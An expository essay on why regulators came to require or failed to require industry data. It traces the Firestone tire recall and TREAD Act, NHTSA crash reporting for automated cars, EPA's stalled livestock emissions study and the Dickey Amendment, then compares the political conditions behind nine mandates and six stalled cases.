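Drug companies had to send their trials to the FDA, so one regulator could compare the successes with the failures. In 2000 no regulator had a similar record for cars and tires. Suppose a steering fault leads to 300 warranty repairs, 20 insurance claims and four lawsuits in different states. Each insurer or lawyer sees only a few cases, which can look like bad luck. The manufacturer receives most of the evidence, but it may keep the repair records in one department and the lawsuits in another. No law required anyone to combine these records, so a company could avoid scrutiny without destroying a document or refusing a test.

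### What each party knew about the Firestone tires

In the 1990s Ford sold the Explorer, a popular sport-utility vehicle, with Firestone tires. The tread on some of these tires peeled away from the steel belts underneath, and the vehicle could then roll over. Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tires on 9 August 2000 and estimated that 6.5 million of them were still in use. By October 2001, 271 deaths had been reported.

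A 2001 NHTSA notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, lists what the agency and the two companies knew before NHTSA opened its investigation on 2 May 2000. NHTSA had received about 46 complaints in ten years. Firestone had received more than 50 times as many claims for injury and property damage. *Rearranging Deck Chairs on the Titanic*, McCallum's article on the law that followed, adds what insurers and lawyers knew.

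| Who | What they had by early 2000 | Whether they had to tell NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Firestone | 193 injury claims, 2,288 property damage claims and 66 lawsuits | Only if NHTSA asked |
| Ford | Its own offers to replace tires in the Persian Gulf, Malaysia and Thailand | No, because the duty covered only actions in the United States |
| State Farm, an insurer | 21 claims since 1992 | No, but it told NHTSA in July 1998 |
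| Lawyers suing Ford and Firestone | A pattern of failures that several had recognised by 1996 | No |

A manufacturer had to notify NHTSA once it learned of a defect and decided in good faith that the defect affected safety. A federal court ruled in the 1980s that a company could not avoid this duty by declining to reach a conclusion. But Firestone did conclude that customers had underinflated or overloaded their tires. When Arizona's Game and Fish Department complained in 1996 about treads separating in hot weather, Firestone's experts examined the tires and blamed poor maintenance.

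The companies also knew the limits of their duty to report. In March 1999, according to McCallum, they worried that advising Explorer owners in Saudi Arabia to replace their tires would mean notifying NHTSA, since Americans could buy the same product. Firestone refused to take part, but Ford went ahead. Neither company told NHTSA. The agency had decided in the 1980s that it had no power to collect data on foreign recalls, and manufacturers had stopped volunteering the data around 1990.

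Firestone's explanation was not absurd, because some tires always fail and a few dozen complaints about tens of millions of tires cannot show whether the factory or the driver is the cause. But Firestone had much more evidence than those complaints. The claims it received began rising in the second half of the 1990s, and its annual sales meeting in early 2000 included a presentation on the high rate of claims for tread separation. Yet both companies said they learned of the high rate only when Ford analysed Firestone's claims, two weeks before the recall. Ford's account is believable because it had not previously seen the data, but Firestone's is hard to reconcile with the presentation at its sales meeting.

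Congressional investigators said company documents indicated that Firestone's engineers already knew of a problem in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firestone Memo Cites Failures in ‘96; Toll Rises* (2000). Firestone admitted that tires had failed a test that year, but said that it had corrected the flaw and that the flaw was unrelated to tread separation.

In its engineering analysis, NHTSA used Firestone's claims database to compare tires from different factories after similar periods of use, which it could not have done with 46 complaints. It found that some tires outside the first recall, made at the Wilson and Joliette factories, were failing much as the recalled tires had at the same age. In October 2001 Firestone agreed to recall another 3.5 million tires.

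### Why lawyers and insurers did not fill the gap

The lawyers who had noticed a pattern had a reason not to alert NHTSA. If the agency found no defect, Firestone could use that finding against their clients. Reporting the pattern might have saved lives, but the lawyers' professional duty was to win their clients' cases.

Firestone would not hand over documents without protective orders barring lawyers from revealing them, according to CBS News' *Hush Money?* (2000). One lawyer, Rowe Brogdon, had a document showing that customers returned more than 1,400 tires from the Wilson factory in 1992 because of actual or suspected belt separations. He could discuss it only after news organisations persuaded a judge to unseal it. His client Kim Van Etten, whose son died in a 1997 crash, agreed to secrecy to avoid a court battle that might have lasted six years. She later said she felt partly responsible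 for the deaths that followed.

A Firestone executive told the Senate that the company needed secrecy for competitive reasons. Lorna Schofield, a corporate lawyer who led an American Bar Association task force on the subject, argued that protective orders speed up cases and that civil courts exist to settle private disputes rather than to publicise society's problems. Her description of civil courts is fair, but it means someone else must warn the public.

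Accounts differ on how much the lawyers' silence mattered. Strategic Safety, a consulting firm that had studied the crashes since 1996, rejected a New York Times article that said unreported lawsuits had hampered Ford and the regulators. In a statement published by Just Auto, the firm said that in June 1999 NHTSA's public database already contained 36 complaints about tires on Ford Explorers and Rangers, and that Ford knew about most of the publicly filed claims because it was a defendant in them. The firm was defending its own conduct, but its point about Ford is a good one, so reports from lawyers would have helped NHTSA more than they would have helped Ford.

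State Farm reported what it knew, but NHTSA did not open an investigation. In *Separations, Blow-Outs, and Fallout*, McDonald (2004) argues that the agency had enough data to act months or even years earlier. That claim may be too strong, and McDonald was a lawyer for Volkswagen of America, which was subject to the new reporting rules. But 21 insurance claims about one type of tire were certainly enough to justify a letter asking Firestone for its records. Unlike EPA with chemicals, NHTSA could request records without first justifying a new rule.

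### Twelve weeks from recall to law

In February 2000 a Houston television station broadcast a report on the tire failures. NHTSA received another 44 complaints by 2 May, almost as many as in the previous ten years. Those complaints led to the investigation, and Firestone announced its recall three months later.

Two House subcommittees held joint hearings on 6 and 21 September. They concluded that NHTSA lacked data on Ford's foreign recalls and on claims against the companies, and had missed trends in the data it did have (House Committee on Commerce, *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act*, 2000). The full committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 5 October, and President Clinton signed it on 1 November, 84 days after the recall announcement.

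Under the TREAD Act, a manufacturer must now tell NHTSA about deaths and serious injuries that someone alleges a defect caused, even if the company disagrees. It must also notify the agency within five working days of deciding on a safety recall abroad if it sells an identical or very similar product in the United States.

The Act also raised the penalties for failing to report defects. The largest fine Ford or Firestone could have faced was $925,000, whereas the August recall cost Firestone more than $1.1 billion. A fine that small would do little to deter a company that expected such a costly recall. Congress raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations to $15 million, which is still small compared with the cost of the recall. It also set prison terms of up to 15 years for people who deliberately mislead NHTSA about defects that have caused death or grievous injury. Under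 a safe harbor provision, anyone who corrects a false or missing report within a reasonable time is protected from penalties.

Congress did not require all of this information to be reported. NHTSA may not make manufacturers submit records they do not have, or impose requirements that are "unduly burdensome". Lawyers still had no duty to report, although McCallum argued that Congress should give them one. In 2001 the American Bar Association relaxed its model ethics rule to let lawyers reveal a client's secrets to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Congress asked only for a study of whether insurers' claims data would be useful.

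### How early warning reporting works

NHTSA had until June 2002 to write the detailed rules and issued them that July. During the drafting, manufacturers objected mainly to the volume of information involved. Thirteen large car makers told NHTSA that in 2000 they had received 9,200 claims or lawsuits alleging death or injury, 12.7 million customer contacts and 99.9 million warranty claims. The tire industry estimated that the rules would cost the whole automotive sector more than $100 million, partly because tire makers sold 24,462 different lines of tires. A lawyer for Nissan feared that "an avalanche of information" might hide the real problems.

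The safety group Public Citizen accepted that too many records could overwhelm the agency. But it pointed out that companies sued over defects had long flooded their opponents with worthless documents as a tactic, while leaving out the important ones.

The final rules deal with the volume mostly by requiring counts. Every three months, a large car maker lists each claim of death or injury separately and reports its production by model and model year. For property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of failures from its own staff and dealers), it gives totals for each part of the vehicle, such as the brakes or steering. It also sends copies of some field reports. Tire makers report fewer categories, and low-volume vehicle manufacturers generally report only deaths.

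Investigators can use the totals to decide where to look. If 40 owners of one model complain about its steering in three months, compared with four owners of a similar model that sold equally well, NHTSA can read the complaints in its own database and ask the manufacturer for its records. If the difference still looks suspicious, it can open a preliminary evaluation. Staff may then carry out an engineering analysis, studying failure rates and possible causes in more detail. NHTSA can then press the company for a recall and, if it refuses, order one. The Firestone case went through much the same stages but began with a television programme.

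The system still depends on someone noticing a problem and complaining to the manufacturer. It could not have revealed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which drivers had no way to notice. It can also miss physical failures. NHTSA said in 2018 that many claims about a Goodyear tire had fallen outside the reporting rules and that courts had sealed the evidence (European Rubber Journal, 2018).

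### Who may see the warnings

The companies then argued over who else could see the data. The TREAD Act lets NHTSA release early warning information only if doing so would help it carry out the law on defects and recalls. Tire makers read this as making all the reports secret. Manufacturers also said rivals could use warranty claims and field reports to study their costs and the quality of their parts.

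In 2003, NHTSA decided to keep all warranty claims, field reports and consumer complaints to manufacturers confidential. Public Citizen sued because drivers couldn't check whether the agency was overlooking a defect. In 2008, the D.C. Circuit rejected the tire makers' claim that the TREAD Act itself exempted all early warning data from public-records requests. The public can now see reports of deaths, injuries and property damage, but the other categories of data generally remain confidential.

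The companies' argument is strongest for warranty claims, because a competitor could use them to learn which supplier's parts break and how often. It is weaker for complaints, since customers can already post them in NHTSA's public database. The compromise also keeps some of the most useful early evidence from the public. A part often causes repairs and complaints before it kills anyone, so outsiders may have to wait for injuries to see a pattern that NHTSA could have seen earlier.

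### The 2021 order on automated cars

Early warning reports were poorly suited to cars that partly or fully drive themselves. They arrive only every three months, do not identify which vehicles have automated systems, and need not include a death unless someone has made a claim or alleged a defect. Companies that operate driverless cars but do not make them may not have to report at all, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains.

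This time NHTSA did not need a new law, because its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on an existing power to make any person file reports or answer specific questions. The agency needed the White House budget office to approve the paperwork, so it asked on 29 June 2021 and received emergency approval for six months the next day (NHTSA (2021)). The order went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*.

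The reporting requirement covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report a crash if the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

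An order is easier to issue and to withdraw than a law. In December 2024 Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping this order. Tesla, whose chief executive Elon Musk was advising Trump, also opposed it. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it from 16 June 2025.

| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days (for vulnerable road users, only if a vehicle hit them) |
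| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Five days | Five days for automated driving, no report for Level 2 |
| Any other crash with automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something |
| No crashes that month | Report saying so | No report |

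NHTSA had a reasonable case for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most serious crashes. The $1,000 threshold mainly exempts minor crashes in which another vehicle ran into the automated one. If a driverless car hits a post, the crash must still be reported even if the damage is slight.

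The change for Level 2 cars is harder to defend. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that tests cars, objected that companies no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed away. A crash can wreck a car without setting off an air bag or sending anyone to hospital, and the failure that caused it might kill someone in a later crash.

The order is more open than early warning reporting. Companies may ask NHTSA for confidentiality on only three fields: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. But these fields contain much of what an outsider would need to work out why the car crashed. IIHS's study of driverless-car crashes, for example, relied on the written accounts.

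### Duplicate reports and unfair comparisons

Manufacturers had complained about filing several reports on one crash. If a company tested another firm's driving software in its cars, both might have to report the same collision. NHTSA agreed that the duplicates had little value and sometimes confused its investigators. Since June 2025, one report has been enough unless another company has materially different information.

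In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the order for another three years. Most of the 14 comments it received, including Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, supported an extension. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main carmakers' association, opposed keeping the order in its current form.

NHTSA expects companies to file about 9,600 reports a year and spend 19,208 hours on them, down from 31,319 under the old version of the order. That would cost the whole industry $2.4 million, at NHTSA's estimated labour cost of about $126 an hour. The Alliance replied that this leaves out the time companies spend deciding which crashes to report. Under the early warning rules alone, its members filed an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. If checking each of those took an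 hour, the cost would nearly double, to about 30 cents per new vehicle sold. The cost could be higher, because the order covers crashes that a company hears about from any source, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the price of a car.

The Alliance has a stronger argument about comparisons between companies, because the reports still lack a denominator such as miles driven. Companies also look worse if their cars transmit crash data automatically, as Tesla's do. Tesla has reported far more Level 2 crashes than any other company.

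Making companies report their mileage is the obvious remedy, but the Alliance did not propose this. The Alliance asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports and to count a crash only if an automated system was on in the five seconds before it, rather than 30. It also wanted any national database to replace state reporting rules.

NHTSA refused to shorten the window or drop Level 2, but it also declined to make companies report mileage or near misses. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the order is meant to identify crashes worth investigating and does not support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

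A few crashes can reveal a defect. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless-car company Avride after identifying 16 crashes, some involving cars that changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. But Avride said that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, and the order gives the public no way to check that.

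The Alliance also objects to NHTSA imposing the reporting duty by order. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, and the Alliance argues that a duty covering so much of the market should go through the normal process for making regulations. NHTSA plans to use that process. It would give manufacturers a formal chance to argue for weaker requirements, but a later administration would find a regulation harder to withdraw than an order.

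## Livestock emissions and gun injuries: measurement that was put off for decades

NHTSA could order companies to report crashes because an existing law let it demand information. EPA has similar powers over air pollution from livestock farms. In 2005 it promised not to sue most of the largest farms while a study measured their emissions, and in October 2026 it abandoned its attempt to turn that study into a usable method for estimating emissions. Federal research on gun injuries stalled for longer, after Congress rewrote part of the CDC's budget in 1996.

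### Why EPA could not tell which farms broke the law

Decomposing manure gives off ammonia and hydrogen sulphide, and livestock barns also release dust and organic vapours. Ammonia can cause chronic lung disease, and hydrogen sulphide can kill quickly at high concentrations. Under the Clean Air Act, a farm that emits too much of certain pollutants needs a permit. The threshold ranges from 250 tons a year where the air is clean to 10 tons where air quality is very poor. Two other laws require reports to the authorities when 100 pounds or more of ammonia or hydrogen sulphide is released in a day.

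Farm pollution is harder to measure than factory pollution, which often leaves through a chimney where a sensor can measure it. It drifts out of barns, manure lagoons and fields, and the amount changes with the weather. The EPA Office of Inspector General's audit *Eleven Years After Agreement, EPA Has Not Developed Reliable Emission Estimation Methods* (2017) reports that by the late 1990s EPA knew it could not say which farms were over the limits. Monitoring for an enforcement case in 2003 showed that two large egg farms emitted 550 and 700 tons of particulates a year.

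EPA's *Animal Feeding Operations Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2005) offered not to sue farms over certain past and continuing violations of the three laws. In return, each farm would pay a penalty of $200 to $1,000, with the total capped at $100,000 for the largest companies. It would also pay about $2,500 towards a national study and let researchers monitor its barns if they selected that farm. The agency argued that suing farms one at a time was slow and changed only the farms it sued.

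The industry's view, according to the trade magazine Provisioner, is that the government had no science to justify enforcement in the first place. Owners signed 2,568 agreements covering about 13,900 farms, including more than 90% of the country's largest. About 1,900 of the signatories were pork producers, according to the National Pork Producers Council's *Comments to NAEMS Research Group on Draft Air Emissions Estimating Methodologies* (2025).

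The protection lasted until EPA published final estimation methods and farms used them to apply for any permits they needed, or until EPA announced that it could not produce the methods. If EPA was late, the protection continued. If pollution controls would cost a farm $200,000, putting them off saves about $10,000 a year at 5% interest, which is more than the farm paid to join. Farmers had little reason to complain to EPA about the delay, though the audit did not accuse them of causing it.

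### A study of 23 farms

University researchers measured emissions from 27 barns and lagoons on 23 farms, about one for every 600 farms in the agreement. They also recorded the weather, the number of animals and how each farm handled its manure. EPA planned to look for statistical relationships in these data so that any farmer could estimate emissions from a few known facts.

In 2003, the National Academy of Sciences had instead recommended a model that follows substances such as nitrogen from the animals' feed into the manure and then into the air, because such a model should work on farms unlike the ones in the study. EPA thought this would take many years and postponed it.

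The study cost about $15 million. Its designers chose to monitor a few sites for up to two years, partly to save the cost of moving equipment. The study's science advisor called the design a compromise between "compliance-minded EPA, budget-minded industry, and publication-minded universities".

Long monitoring captures seasonal changes, but it reveals little about how much farms differ from each other. Suppose average emissions vary between farms with a standard deviation of 40 units, and vary from day to day on one farm with a standard deviation of 60. If researchers spend 700 days at each of three farms, the standard error of their estimate of the national average is:

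√(40²/3 + 60²/2,100) ≈ 23

If they spend 70 days at each of 30 farms, they collect the same number of daily readings, but the standard error falls to about 7. The formula treats each day as independent, so it understates the error for both designs. Even if the national average were exactly right, an estimate for one farm could easily be wrong by 40 units unless the model accounted for why farms differ.

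Critics raised this problem after EPA published the plan in January 2005. EPA had already argued in the notice announcing the agreement that monitoring many more farms would be too expensive and "would not add substantially to the value of the data collected".

| Step | Timetable in 2005 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2005 to 2007 | Summer 2007 to early 2010 |
| Estimation methods | Final versions from 2009 | Partial drafts in 2012, new drafts from 2020 to 2022, a full draft in November 2024, no final version |
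| Permits and pollution controls | In place by 2010 | The agreement never required them, because EPA never finished the methods |

The 2012 drafts covered eight of the 36 combinations of pollutant and source that EPA had planned. In 2013 EPA's Science Advisory Board told the agency not to use the drafts on farms outside the study, because the researchers had monitored too few sites and the models relied on variables that predicted emissions poorly. Work then almost stopped. The staff who had helped design the study had retired, and EPA moved the remaining staff to other projects. It hired a new specialist in January 2017, while the audit was still under way.

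By April 2025, EPA had promised on its *National Air Emissions Monitoring Study* web page to finalize its methods that winter. But EPA (2026) announced on 30 October that it would not finish them, because the data were "too old and too limited". EPA incorrectly said the data came from 2005 to 2007. Monitoring began in summer 2007 and ended in early 2010, according to *National Air Emissions Monitoring Study Data Analysis Update* (Elmore, 2010), a talk given while the analysis was under way. The data are old mostly because EPA took 16 years to decide what to do with them, and barns have changed since they were collected.

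Farm groups welcomed the decision. The National Pork Producers Council had "long pushed" for it, according to WTAQ's *US Pork Producers Express Gratitude for Long-awaited EPA Data Decision* (2026). AgriNews' *EPA brings closure to longtime air agreement uncertainty* (2026) reports that Gregg Doud of the National Milk Producers Federation said nobody could measure "a handful of farms" and apply the numbers to thousands of others. Doud is right about the statistics, but the problem he describes is a reason to measure more farms. EPA said it would keep working with farmers and universities to understand emissions, but it did not announce another monitoring study.

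More measurement might have helped some farmers. The science advisor's analysis indicated that pork and egg farms often exceeded the reporting threshold for ammonia but were unlikely to reach the 250-ton permit threshold for inhalable particles or organic vapours.

EPA plans to notify the participants and then end the agreement. That should also end its promise not to sue, so farms could in theory face enforcement again. But EPA still has no accepted way to estimate farms' emissions, and it has told farmers not to worry about "burdensome regulations".

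### Exempting farms from emission reports

The two reporting laws applied to farms whether or not they had signed the agreement. In 2008 EPA exempted all farms from reporting manure emissions to the federal government, and all but the largest from reporting to state and local authorities. The agency said it had never sent anyone to respond to such a report and could not imagine doing so. The National Pork Producers Council wanted the largest farms exempted too, arguing that the public's wish for information had nothing to do with emergencies.

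The D.C. Circuit struck down the exemption in *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* in April 2017. Judges Williams and Brown pointed out that Congress had required notice of "any release" above the threshold, and the court said the reports "aren't nearly as useless as the EPA makes them out to be". But the court delayed the effect of its ruling, and Congress changed the law before farms had to comply. The FARM Act of March 2018 exempted manure emissions from the federal reports, and EPA extended the exemption to state and local reports in 2019.

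Under President Biden, EPA asked for comments on restoring the local reports, then told a court it was not in a position to go ahead. In August 2025, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the exemption in *Rural Empowerment Association for Community Help v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. Environmental groups appealed. Farm organisations, EPA and 25 states have defended the exemption, arguing in part that unreliable estimates could expose family farms to large penalties, according to Drovers' *EPA and 25 States Join Ag Groups to Defend Emission Exemption*. The lack of a reliable method became an argument against reporting, much as the lack of toxicity data had once stopped EPA from ordering toxicity tests.

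### The farm list that EPA withdrew

EPA also lacked a complete list of large livestock farms. In October 2011, after settling a lawsuit with environmental groups, it proposed a rule under the Clean Water Act to collect basic facts about these farms, without requiring farmers to measure any pollution. EPA would have learned where each farm was, who ran it, how many animals it kept, how much land it had for spreading manure and whether it had a permit.

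Farm groups objected that states already held much of this information, and that a farm's address is usually a family's home address. They feared that a public list would attract vandals and people carrying animal diseases. EPA withdrew the proposal in July 2012 and said it would gather existing records from the states instead.

The privacy concern proved reasonable. In 2013 EPA gave environmental groups the names, addresses and telephone numbers of tens of thousands of farmers, and a federal appeals court later ruled that the agency should have protected those details. EPA could have addressed the concern by collecting the list and withholding home addresses.

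Congress also used the budget to block reporting of greenhouse gases from manure. EPA's 2009 greenhouse gas reporting rule covered the largest manure systems, but from fiscal year 2010 Congress barred the agency from spending money to apply the rule to them.

### The Dickey Amendment

Congress had already used a spending law to restrict research on guns. In 1993 Arthur Kellermann and colleagues published a CDC-funded study in the New England Journal of Medicine that compared 388 people killed in their homes with neighbours of similar age, sex and race. About 45% of the victims' households had kept a gun, compared with 36% of the neighbours' households. After adjusting for differences such as drug use and previous violence, the researchers estimated that a gun in the home multiplied the odds of being killed there by 2.7.

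The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, campaigned to abolish the CDC's injury centre. It failed, but the 1996 spending law included an amendment named after Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas. The amendment said that none of the centre's money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took $2.6 million of the CDC's funding, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before, and reserved it for brain injuries.

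The text did not ban research, but nobody had defined "promote", and a finding that guns are dangerous could be taken as an argument for controlling them. CDC managers had just seen Congress remove the exact amount they spent on the subject. Funding another gun study put the rest of the centre's budget at risk, so they largely stopped funding such research. Michael Luo reported in the New York Times in 2011 that the CDC was asking researchers it funded to tell it about forthcoming papers on firearms, and was passing this information on to the NRA.

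Opponents of the research had two serious objections. The first was that some officials had already made up their minds. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the injury centre, had told a journalist in 1994 that the public should come to see guns as it saw cigarettes, as "dirty, deadly and banned". The second concerned Kellermann's method. People may buy a gun because they expect an attack, which would link guns with killings even if the guns did no harm. The study also left out cases where a gun prevented a crime. A rule against advocacy was a fair response to the first objection, but answering the second required better studies, which the budget cut made less likely.

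Gun research dwindled. In the medical journal JAMA, David Stark and Nigam Shah (2017) used death rates from 30 leading causes to predict how much federal research money each cause would receive. Research on gun violence received $22 million between 2004 and 2015, compared with a predicted $1.4 billion, and produced about 4.5% of the expected number of papers. Death rates are a crude guide to what research should cost, and the comparison cannot show how much of the gap the amendment caused. Gun deaths also fell by more than a quarter between 1993 and 2000, which may have reduced interest in the subject, though interest did not revive much when deaths rose again.

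Dickey later regretted the amendment's effect and joined Rosenberg, a former opponent, in calling for research. In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but it added no money. The amendment stayed in force, but the budget for fiscal year 2020 provided $25 million for the research, split evenly between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. Adjusted for inflation, the CDC's half was almost three times what it had lost in 1996.

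Congress provided the same total each year through fiscal year 2025. But in April 2025 the Trump administration laid off many of the injury centre's staff, and its 2026 budget proposal would have closed the centre.

### What was missing

Livestock emissions rarely cause a sudden event that anyone can trace to one farm. Hydrogen sulphide kills people in manure pits, but usually one or two workers at a time. Neighbours suffer more gradually. Studies cited in the 2017 audit link large hog farms with lower house prices and with asthma symptoms in nearby schools, but a child's asthma has many possible causes.

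Gun violence, by contrast, produced one focusing event after another, but public shock was evidently not enough to secure research funding while opponents could block the budget. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, President Obama told the CDC to resume research and asked Congress for $10 million, but Congress refused. The shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, came a few weeks before the 2018 statement, but the money arrived only after Democrats had won control of the House of Representatives.

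The people most affected also had less political influence than their opponents. Researchers in North Carolina found that residents near hog farms were disproportionately poor and non-white, while national trade groups represented the farmers. Most American gun deaths are suicides, which seldom make national news. Doctors were better organised, but the American Medical Association did not resolve to lobby against the research restrictions until 2016.

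No competitor pushed for measurement in either industry. Shoppers cannot tell which bacon came from a farm with low ammonia emissions, and the 2005 agreement gave no advantage to a producer that measured first. A gun maker with safer products might have gained from research on injuries, but it also risked losing customers. After Smith & Wesson agreed to new safety measures in a 2000 deal with the Clinton administration, gun owners boycotted the company and its sales collapsed.

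Outsiders did have some data, such as the 46,728 gun deaths recorded on death certificates in 2023, but a count of deaths cannot show which policies would prevent them. A 2005 federal law also blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, which makes it harder for lawyers to obtain company documents the way Bilott did from DuPont.

Measuring ammonia from space is the nearest equivalent for livestock to testing milk from shops. In 2018 Martin Van Damme and colleagues reported in Nature that they had used satellite data to identify 248 ammonia hotspots worldwide, 83 of them associated with intensive livestock farming. But a hotspot can be tens of kilometres across and contain many farms. To trace the ammonia to its source, as officials do when they find bird flu in a dairy silo, EPA would have to order individual farms to monitor their emissions case by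 case, the slow process that the 2005 agreement was supposed to replace.

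## Which political conditions ended the resistance

For the 21 years between its 2005 agreement and its decision to give up, EPA had the legal power to make livestock farms monitor their emissions, but that power was evidently not enough to produce measurement. The Sandy Hook shooting was likewise not enough to restart federal gun research. Comparing nine American mandates with six stalled cases gives a rough test of what else mattered.

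### Six questions with yes-or-no answers

| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| Traceable harm | Did a sudden harm, or the sudden discovery of one, make national news, and could people tell what kind of product or business caused it? |
| Outside measurement | Had someone measured the hazard, or counted the missing data, without needing the companies' permission? |
| Split or buyers | Had a company in the industry volunteered the data, or had its customers or partners asked for them? |
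| State or foreign rules | Had a state or an important foreign market already imposed a similar duty? |
| Exposed records | Had a lawsuit or an insider brought out company records about the hazard? |
| Existing power | Could an agency act without a new law? |

For a mandate, the harm counts only if it came to light in the five years before the decision, because public attention fades. The other conditions count if they arose at any time before the decision and still held when it was made. For a stalled case, a condition counts if it held at any point during the stall, and the harm also counts if it came to light in the five years before the stall began. This makes it easier for stalled cases to meet the conditions, since a long stall gives each condition more time to occur.

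The 1976 chemicals law appears below as the start of a stall because the EPA could rarely use it to order tests. PFAS reporting also counts as stalled because companies have not filed any reports yet.

| Case | Traceable harm | Outside measurement | Split or buyers | State or foreign rules | Exposed records | Existing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandates** | | | | | | |
| Evidence that drugs are safe, 1938 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
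| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Drug trial registry, 1997 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Early warnings about cars, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Drug trial results, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stronger chemical testing powers, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
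| Crashes of automated cars, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Milk testing for H5N1, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Total, out of 9* | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Stalled cases** | | | | | | |
| Tests of chemicals already on sale, 1976–2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gun injury research, 1996–2019 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Testing all beef cattle for BSE, 2004–2008 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
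| Livestock air emissions, 2005–2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| National list of large livestock farms, 2011–2012 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| PFAS reporting, 2020–2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Total, out of 6* | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The 2016 chemicals law followed a leak in West Virginia in January 2014 that contaminated the water supply of about 300,000 people with a chemical few scientists had studied. Before the 2021 order, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the press later published a warning that an Uber manager had sent colleagues days before the crash. California already required companies to report crashes of the driverless cars they tested there. Colorado had required dairies to test their milk tanks every week since July 2024, months before the federal order.

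### Harm that people could trace

Traceable harm is the condition that comes closest to being necessary, since it preceded eight of the nine mandates. The exception is the 1997 trial registry, which many companies ignored. Europe's REACH regulation is a stronger counterexample, because it requires more data than any American chemicals law and no single disaster brought it about. Traceable harm is also not sufficient, as it occurred in half of the stalled cases.

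The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. If the 11 yes answers were spread at random across the 15 cases, at least eight would fall among the mandates about 14% of the time.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) reports that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The link looks weaker when we start with the scandals and check whether policy changed afterward. Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, which introduces an interview with the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, says corporate scandals have a mixed record of leading to policy change, especially in the United States.

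In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a neglected problem. Birkland's definition, in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), also requires the public and policymakers to learn of the event at the same time. Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated the agenda. Interest groups often tried to expand or contain an issue afterwards.

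That requirement fits an earthquake better than a product defect, because Firestone had received thousands of claims before most drivers heard of a problem. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) drops the requirement so that corporate scandals count too. The paper reports an experiment with 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which tested whether news of a scandal changes what voters want. Some read an article about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained private information on up to 87 million Facebook users. The others read a neutral article about a retailer.

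Reading about the scandal raised the share of people strongly in favour of regulating technology companies from 36% to 50% among centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% among progressives. The effect was positive in all four countries, but on a five-point scale it was only 0.10 in Britain, compared with 0.32 in the United States. Readers also came to see the issue as more important to them personally. The experiment measured opinions soon after people had read a single article, so it cannot show how long the change lasts or whether any legislature would respond.

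Scandals may no longer unite the public, a worry raised in the magazine Prospect's review of Culpepper and Lee's book on scandals. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. The experiment is some evidence against this worry, since people on the left and right reacted to the Facebook article in much the same way. But everyone in the experiment read the same account, whereas many Americans learned about FTX from partisan news channels.

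### Few people lobby for a small benefit

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation of why it so often takes a scandal to make measurement mandatory. He edited a 1980 book of studies of government agencies, partly to test the theory that industries "capture" their regulators. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, the book's last chapter develops a theory about who bears the burden of a policy and who benefits from it.

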